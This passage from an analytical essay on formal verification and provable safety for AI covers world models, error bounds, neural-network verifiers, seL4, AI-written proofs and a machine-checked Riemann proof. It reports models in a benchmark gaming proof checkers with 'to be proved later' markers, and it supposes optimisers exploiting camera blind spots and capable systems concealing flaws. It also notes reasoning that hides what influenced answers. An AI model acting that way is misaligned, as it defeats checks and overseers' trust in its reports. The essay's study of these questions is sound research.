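Dalrymple and colleagues argue that there is good reason to think the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, and rowhammer doesn't contradict those theories. The problem was that the circuit diagram left out the electrical disturbance between cells. Engineers have to leave out some physical effects, because a diagram that included all of them would be useless for designing a computer, and sometimes they omit one that matters.

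Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, knows about some of the gaps in its proofs. It assumes, for example, that nobody has tampered with the hardware. It also acknowledges in seL4's documentation that the hardware model misses some ways for information to leak. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might learn a secret from how long an operation takes. A user who knows this can take other precautions. Rowhammer was more dangerous because hardly anyone had thought to list it as an assumption.

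Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the physics of processors and sensors, and using hardware that is guaranteed to reveal tampering. These measures would deal with rowhammer, but they would not show that the extended proofs account for every relevant physical effect.

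### Models that are vague on purpose

Ammann accepts that no model matches the world perfectly, but replies that a model only has to be sound, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, as the ranges for wind and demand do in the power-grid plan. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation* because it also allows for much that couldn't happen.

The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let R(*s*) be the set of conditions that the real system could reach from condition *s* in one step, and let M(*s*) be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

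R(*s*) ⊆ M(*s*) for every condition *s* that can arise in the model

Suppose the model's possible starting conditions include the true one. After one step, and by the same argument after every later step, the true condition is still among those the model allows. So if the model never allows an unsafe condition, the real system never reaches one.

This also answers much of the objection about starting conditions. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop before it reaches a person. Its stopping distance is

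speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The robot's speedometer reads 2 metres per second but may be off by 0.1. The brakes take between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to respond, and then slow the robot by 2 to 4 metres per second every second, depending on the floor. Even without the exact values, we can calculate that the robot needs at most 2.1 × 0.2 + 2.1² ÷ 4 = 1.52 metres to stop. If it always starts braking at least 1.6 metres from the nearest person, it will always stop in time.

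In the middle of those ranges, the robot needs only about 0.97 metres, so a gatekeeper that enforced the 1.6-metre rule would refuse many safe movements. The designers also can't allow for every condition. If someone spills oil and the braking rate drops to 1, the robot may need as much as 2.63 metres, and the proof no longer guarantees anyone's safety. The designers could allow for oil from the start by keeping the robot 2.7 metres from everyone, but in a busy warehouse it might hardly ever move.

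A vague model becomes useless when small uncertainties grow quickly. Suppose an error of 1 millimetre in measuring an object's position doubles every second. After 20 seconds, the model has to allow for an error of about a kilometre. It is still sound, but it is almost no help in locating the object, and halving the original error would delay this by only one second. This is why Ammann excludes chaotic systems. Overapproximations can be both sound and informative, as the robot's 1.6-metre rule is. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting under Ammann's post, calls that claim "risible", which is too sweeping. But the rule is informative because stopping distance depends on only three quantities, all of which engineers can measure.

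Sometimes a rougher model is enough. Ammann mentions a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, so the researchers approximated its contact with the ball using three extra springs. The robot could still beat many people. She notes that this approximation has no proven limit on its error, so the example shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not that it is sound.

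### The chance that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and they give a simple way to take this into account. Suppose that someone proves a system safe for *n* steps, and that at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. It is right about the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, about the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The guarantee therefore holds in the real world with probability at least

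(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, the lower limit on the probability that the guarantee holds is only about 37%. With ε = 0.000001, it is 99.9%. The proof and the proof checker's result are the same in both cases. The true probability may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but a lower limit of 37% is not enough to justify switching on a dangerous machine.

The guarantee therefore depends on ε, which seems hard to know. One way to estimate it is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. The rule for passed tests applies here too, so *N* independent correct steps in a row support an ε of about 3/*N*. Being at least 99% sure of the next *n* steps requires *n* × ε to be about 0.01 or less, so *N* has to be about 300 times *n*. This ratio is the same however long a step lasts, so supporting a one-year guarantee would take about 300 years of error-free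 records.

Three hundred identical robots could collect those records in one year. That may be practical for warehouse robots, as long as next year's warehouses resemble this year's, but not for a one-of-a-kind machine or a disaster that must never happen.

Engineers can do better than counting if they understand why a model works. They have that understanding for bridges, where tests of steel carry over from one design to the next. Dickson's strongest cases are those where nobody has a comparable understanding.

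Even a well-supported ε may not apply to the plans an AI system chooses. Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in 1,000 and the system searches through 10,000 plans for the cheapest that passes. About ten will pass only because of the model's mistakes. If leaving out a precaution makes a plan cheaper, those ten may well be among the cheapest. The error rate for the chosen plan could then be far higher than one in 1,000. Rowhammer is similar, since ordinary programs rarely disturb the neighbouring cells enough to matter, but an attacker writes a program to do so.

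Monitoring reduces the risk from errors in the model. If sensors catch 99% of them in time for a backup controller to take over, ε effectively falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the probability of getting safely through 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but objects that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee" but not to the design, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the monitor checks whether it is. However, a monitor can only check what its sensors measure. A monitor that logged every write command would have missed rowhammer, because no program ever wrote to the protected cell.

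Shortening the period that a proof covers also makes each guarantee more reliable. Shorter periods reduce the total risk only if someone checks the real system and corrects the model between them, because 100 guarantees of ten steps each still cover 1,000 steps.

### Proving a DNA sequence harmless

Dalrymple and colleagues have a general reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that the AI systems they fear most could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if a system can predict the world that well, an accurate model must be possible. I don't find this very reassuring, because the system's knowledge might be in a network that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every approved plan.

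Whether a safety proof is feasible depends on what it must prove, as the argument about DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, shows. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro imagined AI design software that would produce only things that were provably safe for humans. Dickson took this literally and argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately minimal cell. Measuring a body in enough detail to start such a simulation would be no easier. By 2024 researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and that map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

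Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Ammann answers that it may be enough to show that a virus can't enter human cells, so nobody needs to predict the course of an illness. Predicting how many times a patient will cough, for example, would take an impossible amount of data. A screening system could reject any sequence for which it can't rule out cell entry. This is another use of overapproximation, and it has a similar drawback. Ammann acknowledges that the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

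Ammann's version is far more manageable than Dickson's, but it would guarantee less, because a substance can poison someone without infecting them. Dalrymple and colleagues want screening to cover toxic chemicals as well as pathogens. Each kind of harm needs its own check, with its own model. Even ruling out infection would require a reliable model of how proteins interact, and Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities in various ways.

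Omohundro offers a still narrower version in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it can't make anything else. The proof would need no biology, because it would cover only the restriction to approved sequences. People would have to trust the board's judgement and the physical security of the machine. The machine also couldn't make any new sequence, however harmless, until the board approved it.

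Omohundro writes that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic way to determine which sequences are safe. That is hard to reconcile with what they wrote in 2023, so Dickson had good reason to attack the stronger claim. But Dickson's criticism doesn't refute the case for an approved list. Machines limited to that list would be a real improvement on machines that make whatever a customer orders.

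### What people wrote and what they meant

A sound model and a valid proof still protect people only from what the specification forbids. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification that describes them, the software that implements it, and reality. Any two of these can fail to match. Even seL4's developers, whose software is among the most thoroughly verified, warn that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't capture.

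The warehouse robot might never touch anyone and still block a fire exit. Its specification has no rule about exits, so the proof would remain valid even if people were trapped. The designers can add such a rule only if they think of it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars. Its supporters say that, under certain assumptions, a car that follows the rules will not *cause* a crash. The car might still hit a child who runs out from behind a van, and the rules would not count it as at fault. That may be the most anyone can ask of a driver, but people who hear that a car is "provably safe" are likely to expect it to avoid such crashes too.

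Specifying that a system must not harm other systems is harder still. Programmers can prove that their own software never reads outside its memory, but to prove that it will never damage anyone else's computer, they would need to describe every way other computers can fail. That includes undiscovered bugs, which a series of ordinary requests might trigger.

People often handle a vague idea like harm by measuring something that usually goes with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone aims for it. Suppose the warehouse counts near misses with cameras. As long as people plan the robots' routes, fewer recorded near misses probably mean fewer real ones. But if an AI system searches thousands of routes for the fewest recorded near misses, it may pick routes through the cameras' blind spots, which would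 lower the count while making the warehouse more dangerous.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly avoid this by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "no more than two recorded near misses a month" rather than "as few as possible." Once a plan meets the limit, the system gains nothing by reducing the number further, which removes one reason to exploit the measure. But if the fastest routes also pass through the blind spots, a system that looks for speed will still choose those routes.

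Ammann prefers specifications that are deliberately stricter than necessary. Designers specify conditions that the system must not enter, rather than trying to write down everything people value. They can often do this for a whole system even when they can't do it for its parts. For example, it is fairly easy to specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The hard part is then building a world model that connects what the camera detects with where the pedestrian actually is.

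Developers could also have a system learn the specification from examples of what people choose. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this has serious problems, because different sets of preferences usually fit the same choices, however many examples there are. People also can't normally read a learned specification, so this approach would lose one of the main advantages of a written one. Ammann is right that most other approaches to AI safety also have to express what people want somehow, and that outsiders can at least inspect and criticise an explicit specification. That makes mistakes easier to find, but people may still not find them before the system does damage.

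### What each side concedes

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Dickson thinks it is worth verifying the code that will run power plants and water treatment works, and expects proofs about cars' and drones' onboard models to help save thousands of lives, but objects that none of this guarantees a car won't crash. Ammann gives up on guarantees for chatbots, chaotic systems and anything that depends on what particular individuals do. She also agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are too complex to reason about, and says that her guarantees concern the world model instead.

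That leaves well-understood systems with a limited number of ways to go wrong, such as electrical grids, supply chains and perhaps a DNA machine with an approved list. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that supporters talk about these closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that securing infrastructure would leave a hostile AI system, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do large-scale harm. That is a plausible argument for sturdier infrastructure, but sturdier infrastructure would not make the AI system itself any less dangerous.

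Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds still disagree about how far sound models can extend beyond these systems, and more argument is unlikely to settle it. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project and says he would love to see one, even if it meant losing a bet.

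## How large a system can be verified

A proof about an AI system can cover the neural network itself or the ordinary software that the network writes. Verifiers can prove modest claims about small networks, but almost nothing about a whole language model. For software, by contrast, people had proved an operating-system kernel correct by 2009, and with AI such proofs now take much less work.

### Bounds and case splitting

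Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier can prove a claim about every input in some range by using *bound propagation*, which means passing the range through the network layer by layer and calculating lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. If every output within the final bounds is acceptable, the claim holds for every input in the range.

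Simple bounds lose track of how neurons are related. Take a tiny network that computes

ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

for *x* between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0. But each ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a verifier that looks only at those two ranges has to allow for every difference from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1.

*Case splitting* fixes this. If *x* is at least 0, both ReLUs leave it unchanged and the result is *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* is negative, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. But the verifier now has two cases to check, and each further neuron it splits can double that number. Ten neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to 2³⁰⁰, far too many to check one by one.

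Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) always lies between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2. When the verifier subtracts one ReLU from the other, the *x*/2 terms cancel and leave a range from −0.5 to 0.5. This proves that the output stays below 0.6, but not that it stays below 0.4. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a common way to keep track of shared inputs, the *zonotope*, which represents a set of values as a centre plus several directions, with a limit on how far a point can move in each. The values of neurons that depend on the same input then vary together.

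The best verifiers combine the two methods in an approach called *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds, split a case only if the bounds are too loose to settle it, and drop each new case once its bounds are tight enough. A neuron whose input is always positive, or always negative, never needs splitting. Difficulty therefore depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many have inputs that could be either positive or negative.

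### Aircraft advice and the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu is the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its advice came from a lookup table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 neural networks as a compact replacement. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn.

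In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks against ten properties. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Many checks ended in a proof and others in a counterexample, but some took days and some never finished. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case.

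Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Most of the counterexamples concern one property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Engineers would still want to know about that failure, though it would probably cause needless turns more often than collisions.

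The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. A few of its results show how much the task matters:

| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the right label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
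| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows a rule over a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but each of its 18 proofs covers only small changes to one photograph. Saying that a network with 138 million parameters has been verified would be true but misleading. The proofs about controllers cover every state the controller is meant to handle, but those networks are tiny.

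The vision transformers did worse than VGG16, although they are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply activations together and use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the people who set these problems had removed most of the easy ones. Even so, they had to simplify the transformers to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

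Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition, trained this way, correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs, on which ordinary networks exceed 95%. A verifier could prove for 66.0% of the photographs that the label is correct and stays correct if each colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% correct and 35.5% proven.

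### Who checks the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Of the 13 programs in the competition, eight gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and another program had 955, mostly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

Some false proofs would go undetected. A verifier called ACT reported proving all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Either ACT is much better at this task or some of its proofs are wrong. It is hard to tell which from the competition results, because a false proof comes to light only if another program finds a counterexample, and the people who set these problems had removed any for which they could find one.

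Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids this difficulty by having a small, simple checker examine every proof. Neural network verifiers don't yet have to produce proofs that can be checked this way. When one reports that a claim holds, the competition accepts the result unless someone shows otherwise. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Such proofs matter more now that AI writes verifiers. Two people built vibecheck, the program in second place, over two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems and had no answers marked wrong. That is impressive, but few people would want to rely on unverified code to certify an aircraft.

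Many verifiers use exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a claim that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may be false when the network runs. The organisers specified the software that runs the networks to make results repeatable, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on rounding.

### What anyone has proved about language models

The largest language models with published weights have a trillion parameters or more. That is at least 7,000 times as many as VGG16, and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers that verifiers had difficulty verifying.

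*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, observes that formal verification has serious trouble with scale and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. A harmful answer, for example, isn't easy to define in the way that a small change to a pixel is.

A verifier also cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to run it on nearly all of them. Proofs about all inputs become practical only if the inputs have a structure that the verifier can exploit, such as a fixed grammar.

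Existing proofs therefore cover pieces of models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on how attention behaves near five sample inputs in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The proof for the competition's sentence filter also covers only part of the system. The filter sorts sentences by topic, for instance to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers, so it doesn't cover rewordings that the language model represents in an unexpected way.

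In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to the sparse dictionaries that researchers use to read a model's activations. They replaced words with synonyms and proved limits on how far a dictionary's reconstruction could then differ from GPT-2's activations. Even in an early layer, the proven limit was about as large as the change the synonyms caused in the activations themselves. The gap grew in later layers, and attacks found inputs that produced large differences, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Retraining one dictionary for verification cut its proven limit by about 90%.

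These proofs are useful progress on faithfulness, but they don't combine into a proof about GPT-2 as a whole. Ladner and Althoff use samples to estimate the range of activations entering each layer, because their verifiers can't compute a proven range through the whole model. They would like to verify each block separately, then show that everything one block can produce lies within the range assumed for the next. For the layer they studied most closely, the range they could handle was about a fifth of what this would require.

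Another option is to prove that unsafe outputs are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods estimate how often rare behaviour occurs but don't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. It proposes a method that would provide this guarantee, giving what Ammann calls a sound bound. Someone would still have to define "unsafe" and specify which prompts users will send. Nobody has yet proved that a widely used chatbot tells the truth, or that it will always refuse to help build a weapon.

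### Proofs that use an explanation

A verifier that understands how a network works might need to check fewer cases. The proof about the bank's formula took one line because anyone reading the formula could see that debt and years cancelled out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this works for transformers.

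Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. A brute-force proof of one model's accuracy runs it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) calculations.

In these models, the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. If the input is 60, 60, 60 and 63, the 63 gets about 93% of the attention. If it is 62, 62, 62 and 63, the 63 gets only about 53%, so mistakes are likely when the other numbers are close to the largest.

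This allows a much shorter proof. The verifier can examine the part of the model that directs attention separately from the part that copies, and it only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, making pessimistic assumptions about everything else. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies, each using the explanation in a different way:

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
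|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Treats attention and copying separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the pattern in the attention weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proof is 16 times shorter than the middle one but guarantees only 70% accuracy, although the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. Across the strategies, shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and there was some evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length.

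Explanation and proof are therefore more closely related than they seem, at least for models this small. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs in turn to grade explanations, which is a harder test to pass than looking plausible, because an inaccurate explanation yields a weak guarantee and a needlessly complicated one yields a long proof.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". After researchers have explained a model's main mechanism, small leftovers remain in its weights that look like noise. Suppose 100 leftovers each add between −0.1 and 0.1 to the output. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.6. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they don't cancel and the total is 10. In one of the strategies, covering the worst case cut the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%.

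More layers make this worse. If ε is the proven error after one layer, the limit after the next is

*K* × ε + *e*

where *K* is the most that the next layer can magnify an error, and *e* is the new error it adds. With *K* = 3, ten layers magnify the original error up to 59,049 times.

Another bottleneck is that people have had to write each proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model. The crosscoder covers what the model represents but leaves out much of how it gets from one representation to the next, and the proof has to treat everything missing as a possible error.

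Verifying a large model by first understanding it would therefore require explaining nearly everything in it, which is far more than circuit tracing can yet do.

### A kernel, and the helicopter that flew with it

Software is easier to verify, because people design it in parts and know what each part is for. The best-known verified example is the seL4 kernel. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing it had taken about two person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of new tools, and was about 200,000 lines long.

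Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. Klein's team estimated that verifying a second, similar kernel would take much less work, perhaps six person-years for the proof. That would still be several times the work of writing the kernel, and 8,700 lines is tiny compared with most commercial software, such as the tens of millions of lines in a modern car.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tested whether a small verified part could protect a large unverified system. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a team of professional hackers took control of it quite easily. Engineers then rebuilt its software around seL4, which kept the flight controls separate from less trusted programs such as the camera software.

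The hackers returned for six weeks to attack the new version, and DARPA let them start inside the camera's part of the system. They could crash that part but couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight. Their failure is what one would expect if the proof about the kernel was right and its assumptions held. It doesn't prove that the helicopter was secure, but such evidence is rare for a proof about a real machine.

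The engineers verified only the component that separated the helicopter's programs from one another, and left the camera software largely as it was. A gatekeeper for an AI system would rely on the same idea, with the barrier around the network as the verified part.

### Programs that AI writes and proves

AI could remove much of the labour that made seL4 so expensive. Off-the-shelf models from 2025 already met most of the Dafny specifications in the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, though far fewer of those in Rust and Lean. Each model was given a specification and wrote a program with a proof. If the proof checker rejected it, the model was given the error messages and tried again, usually up to a limit of five attempts.

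The models sometimes cheated. Proof languages let a programmer mark a step as "to be proved later", and a model could use such a marker to get an incomplete proof past the checker. The researchers therefore searched every answer for tricks of this kind, because a checker's approval is reliable only if the rules for submissions exclude them.

Most of the tasks required only a single function, which is far smaller than a kernel. To verify large programs, engineers give each function a *contract* that states what it requires and what it guarantees. The contract for a division function, for example, might require a nonzero divisor and guarantee the correct quotient. The verifier checks each function against its contract once and then relies on that contract wherever the function is used, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions. Trained networks have no ready-made contracts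 between their layers, so Ladner and Althoff have to try to construct them.

*ConVer* (2026) has language models write these contracts. With contracts from Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model tested, the system verified seven of 11 difficult programs with loops and recursion, as many as the developers managed when they configured it by hand. On another set of 24 hard programs, the method raised the success rate from 42% to 62%. The main limit was the quality of the contracts. The models were small and cheap, and more capable ones would probably do better.

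Other researchers have moved from isolated exercises to existing projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes tasks in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside a real code repository. These tasks are closer to an engineer's job because the model has to work with definitions that other people wrote.

### When proofs are cheap

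Even if AI can supply the proof, people still have to specify what it should prove. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules that program out, but still allows one that would take a thousand years to finish.

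Such gaps occur in practice. Bursuc and colleagues checked a random sample of their translated specifications and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Sometimes the AI translation had lost a condition, and sometimes the human-written original had lacked one. Some tasks in the benchmark also come with ordinary tests, which the researchers hide from the model and run after the proof has succeeded. These tests can catch mistakes in the specification.

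For complex software, the specification can be nearly as hard to read as the code. The 2009 specification for the seL4 kernel was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the kernel's code. To address this, the developers went on to prove simpler facts from it, such as that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. People can judge a statement like that without reading the whole specification.

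Making proofs easier to produce moves much of the difficulty to writing specifications, but how much depends on the software. For some software, the right specification is short and obvious. Decompressing a compressed file should return the original file. A faster version of a program should produce the same output as the old one. No program should read memory that doesn't belong to it. AI could make a great deal of the world's software safer by proving only statements like these.

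AI can also help write specifications, but its mistakes matter more in the statement of what the whole program is for than in the contracts for functions deep inside it. If a model writes a bad contract for an internal function, the proof will usually fail, because the verifier checks the function against the contract and the rest of the program depends on it. If the model gets the top-level statement wrong, the proof can succeed and nobody may notice. People should therefore spend their time on that statement. When proofs are easy to produce, they can test it by asking an AI system to prove facts that ought to follow from it, or to find an absurd program that satisfies it.

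None of this specifies what makes a chatbot helpful and harmless, but it could help to contain one. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI and security what the field should work on. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. The paper's example is preventing an AI system from copying data out without authorisation. Engineers can write this as a rule about which programs may use which network connections, then verify the software that enforces it, however large the contained model is.

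## Whether either target holds for systems more capable than their examiners

A government may one day have to judge an AI system that is better than any of its inspectors at finding flaws in a safety argument, or at hiding them. Supporters of provable safety think proofs would still work, because a proof checker doesn't have to be as capable as whoever found the proof. Explanations look more vulnerable because a person has to understand them.

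### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026. On that day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for mathematicians to read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

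1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not an altered one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several independent proof checkers accepted the whole proof.

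Only the first check required anyone to understand the mathematics, and they needed to understand only the statement. Two of the proof checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Anyone checking a proof from an AI system they don't trust would need to do the same.

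On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. The new version leaves much less to read, though it does not make the theorem more certain.

A proof written for people did less well. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, people had used AI models to find problems in the draft and written to Vakil about them.

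### What certainty is worth without understanding

People can use some results without understanding why they are true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge's code proves that form too, so people can now rely on the test without reading the proof. The practical gain is modest, because mathematicians found a test in 2002 that needs no such assumption. A safety proof would also be useful to people who don't understand it, such as a grid operator who mainly wants the power line not to overload.

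Mathematicians disagree about how much such certainty is worth. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics because it is consistent and supports science reliably. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and are a worse proxy if a machine can produce them without that understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further, writing that "writing down an impenetrable solution is barely progress at all."

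Cohn argues that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they tend to ask the wrong question. This was not a problem with the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had studied for more than 160 years. It could be a problem for AI safety, because people will have studied the specification for a new system for much less time, and a checker can certify that the system meets its specification even if that specification is badly chosen.

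Human understanding of the Riemann proof still lags but is improving. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced the same day. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version would be 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof, but the 22 November draft still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

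The faithfulness problem also arises in mathematics, where people are unusually careful, because a readable proof can differ from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. A reader who knew that Lean had accepted the result might wrongly conclude that the written argument was sound.

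### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts can sometimes learn from a system that is far better than they are. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that were not typical of human play, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

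This is encouraging evidence that people can learn things that only a machine has discovered. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also discarded any concept that they couldn't teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The players were also among the best in the world. The gap in ability between a safety inspector and the system may be much larger, and the system might also conceal information.

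### Whether models write down what drives their answers

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation anyone can read. To test whether this reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers plant a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues influenced models' answers in several ways, for example by arranging sample questions so that the correct answer was always (A). Of the 426 explanations they reviewed that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the influence.

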